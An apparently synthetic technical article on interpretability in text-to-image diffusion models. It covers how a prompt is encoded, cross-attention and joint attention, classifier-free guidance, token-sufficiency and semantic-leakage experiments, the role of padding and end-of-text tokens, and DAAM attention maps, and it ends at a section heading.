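# Interpretability and prompt traceability in text-to-image models

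## From prompt to image, and what it means to trace one to the other

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-studied ones are diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove it in steps while the prompt steers each step. Stable Diffusion works this way, and so does FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. For image generators, a practical form of the problem is to trace parts of a finished picture back to particular words of the prompt and identify the route through the model that connects them.

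The meaning of tracing an image to its prompt depends a good deal on how the model is built, so it helps to follow one prompt, "a green dog on a red sofa", from text to pixels.

### The path of one prompt

*What the DAAM* (2022), an early study of Stable Diffusion, lists three components of the model: a language model that encodes the prompt, a network that removes noise (the denoiser), and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and a compressed form of the image.

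Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words like these seven usually get one token each, and filler tokens (padding) bring the prompt to a fixed length. The text encoder then turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder takes context into account, so the vector for "dog" can already include information from "green".

Text-to-image models differ in their text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of image–text pairs. This encoder is small, with 123 million parameters compared with the denoiser's 860 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). FLUX.1 has two encoders. T5, a Google language model trained only on text, supplies one vector per token, and CLIP supplies a single "pooled" vector for the whole prompt.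 This description comes from *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, in which Greenberg (2025) reconstructed the design from the public code because the developers had released no technical documentation. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5. Its denoiser receives 154 token vectors of 4,096 numbers each, plus a pooled vector of 2,048 numbers, according to Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. Stable Diffusion 1.x and 3 both keep their text encoders frozen, meaning that training the image part does not change them.

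The picture starts as random numbers fixed by a seed, so two runs with the same seed start from identical noise. The noise is smaller than the final image because diffusion here takes place in a compressed "latent" space, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced for this purpose. A typical autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8. A 256×256 image with three colour channels becomes a 32×32 grid with four channels, which has 48 times fewer numbers. FLUX.1 uses 16 channels and groups the grid into 2×2 patches, so a 1024×1024 picture becomes 4,096 image patches.

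The denoiser learned its job from damaged images. Under rectified flow, the training scheme of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, a clean latent $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ mix along a straight line,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction $\epsilon - x_0$ from the mixture. (Earlier models usually predict the noise itself.) Generation runs the line backwards. It starts at pure noise, $t=1$; at each step the network estimates the direction, and a sampler moves the latent a little way towards a clean image. A few dozen steps are common. At every one of them the denoiser receives the current latent, the position in the schedule and the same encoded prompt.

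Finally, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass, without receiving the prompt. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) state in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, the developers' short account of FLUX.1, that the model discards its text tokens before decoding. The prompt can therefore affect the details the decoder fills in only through the latent. How much this matters varies by model. When Batifol and colleagues compressed and restored 4,096 photographs, the FLUX.1 autoencoder reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy) of 31.1, against 25.0 for the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder.

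### How an image position reads the words

Inside the denoiser, the prompt reaches the image mainly through attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each image position produces a query, a row of $Q$. Each text token produces a key and a value, rows of $K$ and $V$. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

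Take one position on the dog's back, and only the tokens "green", "dog" and "sofa". Let the query be $(1,2,1,0)$ and the keys $(0,2,0,1)$, $(2,1,2,0)$ and $(0,1,0,3)$. The products are 4, 6 and 2. Since $d=4$, dividing by $\sqrt 4 = 2$ gives 2, 3 and 1, and the softmax gives

$$\frac{(e^2,\;e^3,\;e^1)}{e^2+e^3+e^1} \approx (0.245,\;0.665,\;0.090).$$

Now let the values be $(3,0)$ for "green", $(0,1)$ for "dog" and $(1,1)$ for "sofa". The position receives

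$$0.245\,(3,0)+0.665\,(0,1)+0.090\,(1,1)\approx(0.82,\;0.76).$$

"Dog" has by far the largest weight, but "green" contributes more to the result (0.73 against 0.67) because its value vector is longer. An attention map colours each image position by its weight for one token and leaves out the value vectors.

These numbers are invented, and a real model produces many more of them. Each layer runs many such calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, for thousands of positions. This happens in dozens of layers at every denoising step. Anyone who wants a single map for "dog" has to choose which heads, layers and steps to average over.

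### Fixed words and changing words

Older and newer models differ in what happens to the text vectors, and the difference bears directly on tracing.

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and SDXL use a U-Net, a convolutional denoiser, with cross-attention. Queries come from the image, keys and values from the encoded prompt:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at some layer, $\tau(y)$ for the encoded prompt, and the $W$ matrices are learned. The encoded prompt affects the image features but is not changed by them. Each layer applies its own matrices, but the input vector for "dog" is the same at every layer and step.

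Esser and colleagues argued that a fixed text representation "is not ideal", and built Stable Diffusion 3 around joint attention. Their multimodal diffusion transformer puts text tokens and image patches into one sequence, with separate weights for each kind, and runs a single attention operation over all of them. *Seg4Diff* (2025) identifies four paths for information in that operation: image to image, text to image, image to text, and text to text. Each block then passes updated text vectors to the next, which *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) identifies as the main difference from U-Nets.

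So when an image patch in a late block attends to the "dog" slot, it reads a vector that may by then hold information about the sofa or the half-formed picture. FLUX.1 mixes text and image further. In its initial "double-stream" blocks, the two interact only through attention, but the 38 "single-stream" blocks that follow also process both with the same weights. The drift is limited because the encoded prompt enters afresh at every denoising step. Changes to the text vectors therefore last only one step, and anything that carries over must do so through the latent.

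The text also influences the image by a second route. In FLUX.1, the pooled CLIP vector and the timestep together set the scale, shift and gate values of each block, as *DifFRACT* (2026) and *SHIFT* (2026) both describe. This signal acts on the whole block at once and appears in no attention map. Esser and colleagues say that the pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text, which is why their model also needs the token vectors. That coarse information could still include "dog" or "red", and a trace that relies on attention alone would miss its effect.

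### Guidance

A denoiser that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they withhold the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. At each generation step they run the network both ways and combine the results:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(z_t)$$

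Here $c$ is the prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. Many implementations write the same rule as $\epsilon(z_t)+s\,[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)]$ with $s=1+w$, the form used in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). If the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, $s=5$ gives $0.2+5\times0.3=1.7$, well beyond either prediction.

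Guidance improves image quality but reduces variety, as Ho and Salimans showed. It also complicates tracing, because the amplified difference between two runs shapes the image, while an attention map comes from only one of them. Some later models do away with the separate second run. For the public "dev" version of FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model, Batifol and colleagues used guidance distillation, which trains a network to produce the guided result in one pass. The comparison with the empty prompt is then built into the weights, where nobody can read it directly.

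### Generators that work in sequence

Autoregressive image generators represent an image as a sequence of discrete tokens and predict them in order, much as a language model predicts text, instead of gradually removing noise. The probability of an image is $p(X)=\prod_i p(X_i \mid X_{<i})$, so each token depends on those before it. Some models generate the image patch by patch, while others generate a coarse version of the whole image and then finer ones. A word can therefore affect a late token directly or through earlier image tokens, which the model does not go back to revise. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the result can depend on an early token. Infinity-2B generates an image over 13 scales, beginning with a single token for the entire canvas. Removing that token from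 the start cut the model's score on GenEval, a set of 553 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, from 64.56 to 11.37. Removing it only from the eighth scale onwards left the score at 63.35. In FLUX.1, removing three heavily attended tokens throughout generation lowered the score only from 67.14 to 64.81.

### Four things that tracing can mean

Suppose the finished picture shows a green dog on a red sofa, in front of a window. The word "dog" corresponds to a region of the picture, and *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for that region token grounding. Some words have no region of their own, such as "on", which describes the dog's position relative to the sofa.

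Matching a word to a region of the image doesn't establish whether the image would change without that word. If "red" were removed from the prompt, the sofa might still be red, because of the seed or because the training pictures contained many red sofas. In that case "red" had no effect, even though it had an obvious region. The word "on" may have a large effect on the layout without matching any region.

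Finding which component carried the effect, whether the text encoder, a layer of the denoiser or a few attention heads, requires changing something inside the model. Prakash and colleagues built a toolkit that can scale, zero or corrupt the output of a chosen component at chosen steps and rank the components by how much the image changes. They point out that a diffusion system offers many more places to intervene than a language model, since its components run again at every step.

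Some details, such as the window and the dog's breed, did not come from any word in the prompt. The two most likely sources are the starting noise and the patterns the model learned in training.

The starting noise affects the image more than one might expect. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports a classifier that identifies a generated image's seed from 1,024 candidates with 99.9% accuracy, across varied prompts. Seeds also influenced style, composition and quality. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated images from prompts of the form "Four {object category}, {background setting}", and each seed tended to place the objects in particular areas. Seed 50 produced 14 correct images out of 16, while seed 23 produced only 3. *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models* (Ban and Wang, 2024) identifies patches of starting noise that tend to trigger an object.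 Transplanting such a patch into other noise made an object appear at the new location. This is good evidence that the noise helps determine where the dog sits, although the prompt determines whether there is one.

Training habits are harder to identify. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) sorts unrequested content into objects (a rider on "a horse"), attributes ("a doctor" who is always male and in a white coat) and relations ("a man and a dog" in which the man holds a leash). It is a position paper, so it proposes these categories without measuring how often each occurs. For *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) grouped more than 750,000 images from the commercial generator Midjourney by visual similarity, then looked for groups whose prompts had little in common. They found recurring "default images",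 such as a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face, which can appear when the system does not recognise the prompt. These images plainly depend little on the prompt's wording, but Midjourney's internals are closed, so the paper's explanation of why they appear remains a conjecture.

A simple way to separate the two suspects is to keep the prompt and change the seed. Details that vary come from the noise, and unrequested details that persist probably come from training. The balance is different in models that developers have distilled to run in a few steps. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, show that SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell] produce much the same picture again and again for one prompt. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, compared distilled models with their slower originals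 and located the largest loss of response to the noise in the very first step. In a four-step FLUX.1 model, their small correction raised a measure of diversity by 48.3%. Until someone applies such a fix, an unrequested window in a distilled model's picture is more likely a habit than an accident of the seed. (Some systems also rewrite the prompt beforehand. The instructions to the rewriter in *Lens* (2026) permit it to add visual details, so the window may come from a word that the user never typed.)

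The boundary of this last category is blurry. Deleting the word "doctor" would probably remove the doctor's white coat, so by the deletion test the coat comes from that word. Kasaei and Rohban would call the coat a hallucination, because the prompt does not imply it. I think both are right, because the deletion test concerns causes, while their definition concerns what the user asked for.

### Three image measures

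Researchers rely on a few standard numbers to compare images:

- Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network; lower is better.
- CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the prompt; higher means a closer match.
- Overlap with a segmentation mask, or intersection over union, divides the area that a predicted region shares with a hand-drawn outline by the area that the two cover together; 1 is a perfect fit.

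None of these shows where an image's content came from, because an image can match its prompt closely for reasons unrelated to the word under study.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In the standard terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A heat map that highlights exactly the dog in an image is plausible, but it may not be faithful to what the model computed. Although the paper is about language models, the distinction carries over to text-to-image models without much trouble.

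Jacovi and Goldberg set strict rules for testing faithfulness. A test should not rely on human judgement of the explanation, since people who already understood the model would not need one, or on human labels of the correct answer. By that standard, overlap with a segmentation mask is evidence of plausibility, because it shows that the map matches where a person marked the dog. A map could score well because image features in the dog's region resemble the word "dog", even if the generator did not use that resemblance to draw anything. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is faithful everywhere, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They ask researchers to report degrees of faithfulness and to state which models and inputs an explanation holds for.

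A common test of an explanation is erasure, which means removing the part it marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Heat maps naturally suggest this test, but they also assume that the parts contribute independently, which is false for attention because the weights must sum to 1. In the worked example, masking "dog" raises the weight of "green" from 0.245 to 0.731, though nothing about "green" has changed. Deleting the word from the prompt changes even more, since the text encoder then processes the other tokens in a new context.

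Still, an intervention gives information that observation cannot. A map of high attention on "dog" shows only a correlation between a word and a region. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, reserve the word "causal" for experiments that alter an internal computation and hold everything else fixed, including the prompt and the seed. A new seed would rearrange the picture by itself, and nobody could tell that change from the effect of the intervention. Each pair of images, with and without the intervention, shows the effect for only one seed, so a general claim needs many pairs.

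Wu and Summa tested the tokens that receive the most attention in Stable Diffusion 3 by masking them. In a middle layer, the top token drew about 9.5% of all attention. When they blocked it in every head, over 553 prompts, the CLIP score changed by −0.0005 (95% interval −0.0017 to +0.0007). The images changed about six times as much as when random tokens were masked, but they matched their prompts as well as before. The tokens evidently affected the images, but not in the way attention maps would suggest. These results are limited because the main tests masked only one or three layers, so other layers could still use the same tokens, and because CLIP scores can miss errors such as making the wrong object green.

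Li and colleagues found a similar gap in FLUX.1, where attention concentrates on positions such as the last text slot and the bottom-left corner of the image. Discouraging attention to these positions in the 50 heads that focus on them most lowered the average of four quality scores by 0.19%, while removing those heads lowered it by 4.19%. The larger drop should be compared with the effect of removing random heads. In another model, Z-Image, removing the 50 heads selected this way lowered the average by 2.36%, and removing 50 random heads lowered it by 1.84%.

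## How the text encoder spreads a word's meaning across tokens

The text encoder mixes information between token positions before the denoiser uses it, so the vector in the "dog" position may describe a dog, the whole scene, or very little. Most methods of tracing an image to its prompt still treat whatever the denoiser does with that vector as the effect of the word "dog". Only experiments can show what the vector describes, and the answer differs between encoders.

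### Generating an image from a few tokens

The most direct experiment gives the denoiser only part of the encoded prompt. Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, used it to study filler tokens, and Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, applied it to single words. It goes as follows:

1. Encode the whole prompt, which gives the vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$. Any mixing between words in the encoder has now happened.
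2. Encode a second sequence of the same length that contains only padding tokens. Its vectors $p_1,\dots,p_N$ are "clean", since no word of the prompt could affect them.
3. Choose a set $S$ of positions to keep, and fill all the others with clean padding.
4. Give the mixed sequence to the denoiser and generate an image as usual.
5. Check whether the image shows the thing in question.

The sequence that the denoiser receives is therefore

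$$u_i = m_i\,h_i + (1-m_i)\,p_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for the positions in $S$ and 0 for the rest.

T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". FLUX.1 draws a pelican from "lic" alone, but not from "pe" or "an" alone. Clean padding is a better replacement for the other tokens than zeros because the denoiser still gets a sequence of normal length made of ordinary encoder outputs. This test shows only that "lic" is enough for the denoiser to draw a pelican. In a normal run, the denoiser might get information about the pelican from several sources at once.

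### One or two tokens usually suffice

Kaplan and colleagues used 1,053 prompts of 4 to 20 words and four models. FLUX.1 [schnell] and FLUX.1 [dev] rely mainly on T5, SDXL-Turbo uses CLIP, and SANA uses Gemma, a Google language model. They counted a fixed expression such as "hot air balloon" as one item, and kept 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives. They used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to judge the images.

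In FLUX.1 [schnell], 89% of items had at least one token that was enough to draw the item by itself, and most of these items had only one or two such tokens. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the token "Gate" is enough to draw the whole bridge. Among items with several tokens, 52% of the tokens were not enough by themselves. Spelling is a poor guide to which tokens are enough, since even the "T" of "T-shirt" is. When no single token was enough, an image made from all of the item's tokens also lacked the item in 88% of cases, so the model had probably failed on the word altogether rather than spread its meaning across several tokens.

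The leftover tokens can be removed with little harm. Kaplan and colleagues replaced them with clean padding in 339 prompts, and 98.9% of the prompts that had worked before still worked. Overall accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.0%, but that is a net gain of only 12 prompts, so the evidence that removal helps is weaker than the evidence that it is harmless.

All of these results depend on Qwen2-VL's labels. To check them, three people labelled 100 cases by hand. Qwen2-VL was right in 92.7% of the cases about tokens within an item, but in only 81.0% of the cases about influence between items.

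### When one word changes another

To test whether items influence each other, Kaplan and colleagues generated two images of each item, one from its vectors in the full prompt and one from its vectors when encoded alone. If "reflection" produces a lake when its vectors come from "tree reflection in the lake", but not when it is encoded alone, the lake must have come from the context.

In FLUX.1 [schnell] this happened in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs. The "dog" in "a green dog" contained nothing visibly green, so the encoder mostly does not do the mixing it could do in this prompt. Some of the 10.65% is harmless, because "old" and "man" should merge in a picture of an old man. Without such pairs, the figure is 6.5%. Both figures are imprecise because the judge errs about one time in five on this kind of question.

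Other words in a prompt can give a word the wrong meaning, which is usually called semantic leakage. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produces a pool table, but it produces a swimming pool if "table" is replaced with "chair". Leakage tends to affect words with two meanings. For example, bats around a baseball stadium become baseball bats, and a zebra beside a bus station becomes a zebra crossing.

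Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts of this sort, all with a clear intended meaning that the model had missed. In 93% of them, the ambiguous item already had the wrong meaning when they generated an image from its own vectors, which places the error in the encoder. They fixed this by encoding the item separately (for example, "standing zebra" without the bus station) and putting the resulting vectors into the full prompt. Misreadings fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1 [schnell] and from 79% to 20% in FLUX.1 [dev]. The starting rates are a poor guide to ordinary prompts because the researchers had selected for failure. A rival method, which confines each item to its own box in the image, reduced misreadings only to 43% and 39%, which makes sense if the vector is wrong before the denoiser receives it.

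Leakage also occurs in Nano-Banana, a closed Google model, though less often. Its internal vectors are not accessible, so the test was to change the misleading cue, for example from a baseball stadium to a football stadium, and see whether the intended meaning came back. By this measure, leakage occurred in 26% of the prompts, and in 42% of those where the ambiguous word came after its cue.

Small shifts in a word's meaning may be the hardest to trace. "A businesswoman on a runway" produces a fashion runway, while "a businessman on a runway" produces an airport. The vector for "runway" contains the difference, but the word that caused it is at the other end of the prompt.

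### Watching the encoder layer by layer

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, examined how these mixtures form. They took all the vectors, padding included, from an intermediate encoder layer $l$, passed them through the encoder's final normalisation step $\mathrm{ln}_f$, and let the denoiser draw the result:

$$I=\mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^{l})\big).$$

Diffusion Lens generates images from the intermediate layers of a text encoder and needs no extra training. The paper applies the method to every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 (CLIP) and DeepFloyd IF (T5). People, with some help from GPT-4V, answered questions about the images.

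In the T5 model, single objects appear between layers 4 and 16, an object with a colour between 16 and 20, and two coloured objects only in the final layers, between 20 and 24. Early layers behave like a "bag of concepts". For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produces a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produces clouds of frosting, and only the last layer puts the cake on a cloud. The relation between the words, which has no obvious token of its own, appears last.

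The two encoders differed in which noun appeared first. With CLIP it was usually the noun that came first in the sentence. With T5 it was more often the noun on which the other depends grammatically: even when that noun came second, it appeared earlier in 52% of prompts, against 36% for the other noun. (Each comparison used about 40 prompts, so the exact percentages are shaky.)

Later layers can also spoil a correct reading. Among failures on simple prompts, with one coloured object or one spatial relation, about 80% had produced a correct image from an earlier layer. This is fairly strong evidence, because the denoiser actually drew the right picture. A blank or muddled early image is weaker evidence, since the denoiser learned only from final-layer vectors and may be unable to read a concept that is already there. (Causal tracing addresses a different question, namely which layers make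 a concept appear in the final image.)

### The end-of-text token

CLIP reads from left to right, so each vector can contain information only from its own position and earlier ones. Its training compares an image with the vector at the end-of-text position, which therefore has to summarise the whole prompt. This leaves many items without a sufficient token, 55% in SDXL-Turbo compared with 11% in FLUX.1 [schnell]. Images made from the end-of-text token alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt. The single-word test puts CLIP at a slight disadvantage, because blanking everything else also blanks the summary, but the summary clearly holds most of the content. *Padding Tone* reports similar results, with the end-of-text token alone reaching a CLIP score of 0.30 in SDXL and 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 0.34 and 0.33 for the full prompt.

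Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested whether the word vectors or the end-of-text vectors, which summarise the prompt, have more influence on the image. They took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", swapped the end-of-text vectors within each pair, and generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images matched the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors better than the one that supplied the words, with average scores of 0.44 and 0.33 on BLIP-VQA, which is based on a model's answers to questions about the image. The end-of-text vectors mostly determined the object and its overall shape, within the first few denoising steps. Colours and textures from the words sometimes survived, presumably because a colour doesn't conflict with the other prompt's outline.

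End-of-text tokens influence the image partly because there are so many of them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fills all its unused positions with these tokens, so a three-word prompt comes with more than 70. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words to leave less room for end-of-text tokens, the images shifted back towards the words. The word tokens also affect the image. Blanking them lowered the BLIP-VQA score from 0.90 to 0.75, and blanking the end-of-text tokens lowered it to 0.54.

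In a further variant, Yi and colleagues swapped only the keys of the end-of-text tokens, which help set the attention weights, and the images still matched the words (0.71 against 0.24). Swapping only the values, which attention maps don't show, moved the images about halfway (0.37 against 0.40). An attention map would therefore not show most of the end-of-text tokens' influence.

### Padding: empty, full, or filled along the way

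Language models normally ignore padding, the filler tokens that extend a prompt to a fixed length, but image generators usually let the denoiser attend to it like any other token. There can be a lot of padding, since FLUX.1, for example, extends a prompt to 512 positions. *Padding Tone* tested whether padding affects the images in six models, using 500 prompts and ten seeds per prompt. It generated one set of images from the prompt's own tokens plus clean padding, and another from padding that the encoder had processed along with the prompt, with the prompt's tokens blanked out.

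The table gives the kernel inception distance (KID) between each set of images and the images from the intact prompt. A lower value means the two sets are more alike. KID is similar to FID but works better on small samples.

| Model | Text encoder | Prompt tokens only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
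| LDM | trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

When the encoder is frozen, the padding holds no usable content, and replacing it changes almost nothing in the image. SDXL, the sixth model, also has a frozen encoder and showed the same pattern in its CLIP scores. When the encoder is trained together with the image generator, the padding does hold content. In LLaMA-UNet, which connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net, the padding alone reproduces the original images better than the words do. The padding closest to the words holds the most content. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. When the researchers scaled down the weights that LLaMA had gained in this training, fewer padding tokens held usable content, so the training evidently put it there. Developers of chest X-ray generators also choose between a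 frozen and a trained encoder.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an exception to the rule. Its encoder is frozen, but its padding consists of end-of-text tokens, which carry information.

Padding tokens that carry no information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder can still gain some later, because joint attention in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 updates every text position, including padding. *Padding Tone* tested this by running the full prompt alongside an all-padding prompt. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, it replaced either the words or the padding with vectors from the all-padding run, called clean padding. In FLUX.1, images generated from the words alone matched the prompt as well as those from the intact input, with a CLIP score of 0.33 for both. The padding alone scored 0.22, and clean padding scored 0.10. Similarity to the original image was 0.91 for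 the words alone, 0.72 for the padding alone and 0.46 for clean padding.

The padding therefore collects information from the prompt during denoising, apparently more about style than subject. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced an image with a cosy style that otherwise matched the prompt poorly. *Padding Tone* compares these positions to registers, spare slots in which a network stores intermediate results, and reports the same behaviour in Stable Diffusion 3. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) provides a further hint by reporting that some text tokens in large models of this type have abnormally large vectors, as registers often do.

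*Seg4Diff* shows that individual padding tokens attend to distinct regions of the image even when the prompt is empty, so a clear attention map for a padding token does not prove that the token holds part of the prompt.

### What newer encoders change

The two 2024 studies describe CLIP and T5. Since then, developers have moved to general language models. SANA uses Gemma, Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, and FLUX.2 uses Mistral or Qwen3, depending on the version.

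Gemma reads from left to right, as CLIP does, and the last token of an item usually carries its meaning. One item influences another in 17.45% of pairs, which is more often than with T5. Items influence only those that come after them, so "black baseball" affects "hat" but not the reverse. Kaplan and colleagues found no dominant end-of-text token in SANA, so CLIP's summary token probably comes from its training objective rather than its reading direction.

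Chat-style encoders add another kind of filler by wrapping the prompt in a fixed template, with markers for whose turn it is. Some of these template tokens reach the denoiser. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied the five that follow the prompt in Qwen-Image. These tokens carry almost no information about the prompt when they leave the encoder. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually changed the image little (median similarity 0.99), although a few images lost their object. But inside the denoiser, the five tokens received 76% of the attention from image positions to text on short prompts. On prompts averaging 82 tokens, their share fell to 29%, though each still received about seven times as much attention as a token from the prompt's words.

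Li and colleagues then traced how the template tokens acquire content. With the prompt "an apple", the apple remained when they stopped the template tokens from attending to the words, but disappeared within two blocks when they stopped those tokens from attending to the image. The object seems to pass from the words into the image in the first block, and from the image into the template tokens in the second, where later blocks can use it. The evidence comes from single-step runs on simple prompts. Swapping the template tokens' vectors for those of "a banana" destroyed the apple without producing a banana, so the image positions must themselves hold much of the object's identity.

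In editing models, text positions can even hold content that did not come from the words. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) gave FLUX.2 a reference picture and an instruction such as "draw a cup in this color". They then took the text vectors from partway through the denoiser and used them to generate a new image without the reference. The reference's colour appeared in the new image in 100% of cases and its style in 92%, but a person's identity never did. They found this content in the padding.

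Recent models, however, mostly don't need the context in the encoder's output. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced every token's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This keeps the word and its position but removes what the rest of the prompt contributed. In Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, an automatic judge rated the resulting images no worse than the originals in at least 65% of comparisons on most benchmarks. It rated the originals no worse in 70–90%. The substitution did poorly on lettering inside the image and on long prompts.

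The procedure almost always failed in the older U-Nets, with success rates of 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL. Part of the reason may be that both models use CLIP, and the procedure presumably wipes CLIP's end-of-text summary along with the rest of the context. But when Spingarn and colleagues compared a small transformer and a small U-Net that shared a frozen T5 encoder, the success rate was still 68% for the transformer and only 26% for the U-Net.

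A transformer denoiser can learn to depend on how the text encoder mixes information across tokens. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in the spatial relation given by the prompt. When the words were encoded as random, context-free vectors, the model used separate attention heads to read the relation and the shapes. With T5 as the text encoder, it read both from a single token, and adding one filler word to the prompt sharply reduced its accuracy.

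### Consequences for word-by-word explanations

Per-word heat maps rely on the assumption that a word affects the image through its own token positions. This is a fair approximation for most nouns in a T5-based model but a poor one for CLIP-based models. Even with T5, the map has to cover all of the word's tokens, because the one that matters may be a fragment such as "lic". In CLIP-based models, when Yi and colleagues replaced one prompt's end-of-text tokens with another's, the attention map for a noun in the first prompt took the shape of the object in the second. A map for "chair" could therefore show a clear outline even if the image contained no chair.

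The same difficulty affects interventions, because removing a word before encoding and blanking its position afterwards are different experiments. With "a pool by a table", changing "table" to "chair" before encoding gives a swimming pool. Blanking the "table" position after encoding should still give a pool table, since the vector for "pool" is enough to produce one. The difference between the two results measures how much of a word's effect comes through other positions. In models with joint attention, the blanking has to be repeated before every block and at every step, as in *Padding Tone*, because each block can refill the position from the image.

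## Attention maps that link words to image regions

Attention maps are the usual way to connect a word with part of an image, even though a token's vector may describe more or less than its word. A model produces thousands of these maps for each word, and the methods below differ mainly in which maps they use and how they combine them.

### Adding up the attention

DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) adds all of these attention maps together. *What the DAAM* introduced it for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and most later methods are variations on it. The paper used attention partly because two alternatives were unsuitable. Gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each input, would have required a separate calculation for every pixel through all the denoising steps. Changing the input slightly and comparing the results didn't work because even minor changes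 gave very different images in pilot experiments.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate the image as usual. At every denoising step, record the attention weight between each image position and the chosen word, separately for each cross-attention layer and head.
2. Enlarge every map to the size of the image. The deeper layers of a U-Net work on coarser grids, so their maps start out smaller.
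3. Add the enlarged maps together.
4. To get a yes-or-no region, keep the pixels whose total is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the word's highest total.

In symbols, with $\tilde F$ for an enlarged map, $k$ for the word, and $t$, $i$ and $h$ for the step, layer and head:

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t,i,h}\tilde F^{(i,h)}_{t,k}[x,y],\qquad \mathrm{mask}_k[x,y]=1\ \text{ if }\ D_k[x,y]\ge \tau\,\max D_k.$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a run of 50 steps gives 6,400 maps per word. Adding these maps gives each pixel a total, and the word's mask contains every pixel whose total is at least $\tau$ times the highest total. If the highest total is 50 and $\tau=0.4$, the cut-off is 20. Because the cut-off is relative to each word's highest total, every word gets a mask, and so does a comma that receives little attention anywhere.

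Adding attention maps over the denoising steps hides how they change. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) kept the maps for each step separate, using 60 prompts with 16 seeds each in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The maps moved around most in the early steps and then settled. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late maps put "apple" on the fruit and "table" across the surface below it. A DAAM map combines these late maps with the unsettled early ones.

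### Tests against outlines and human ratings
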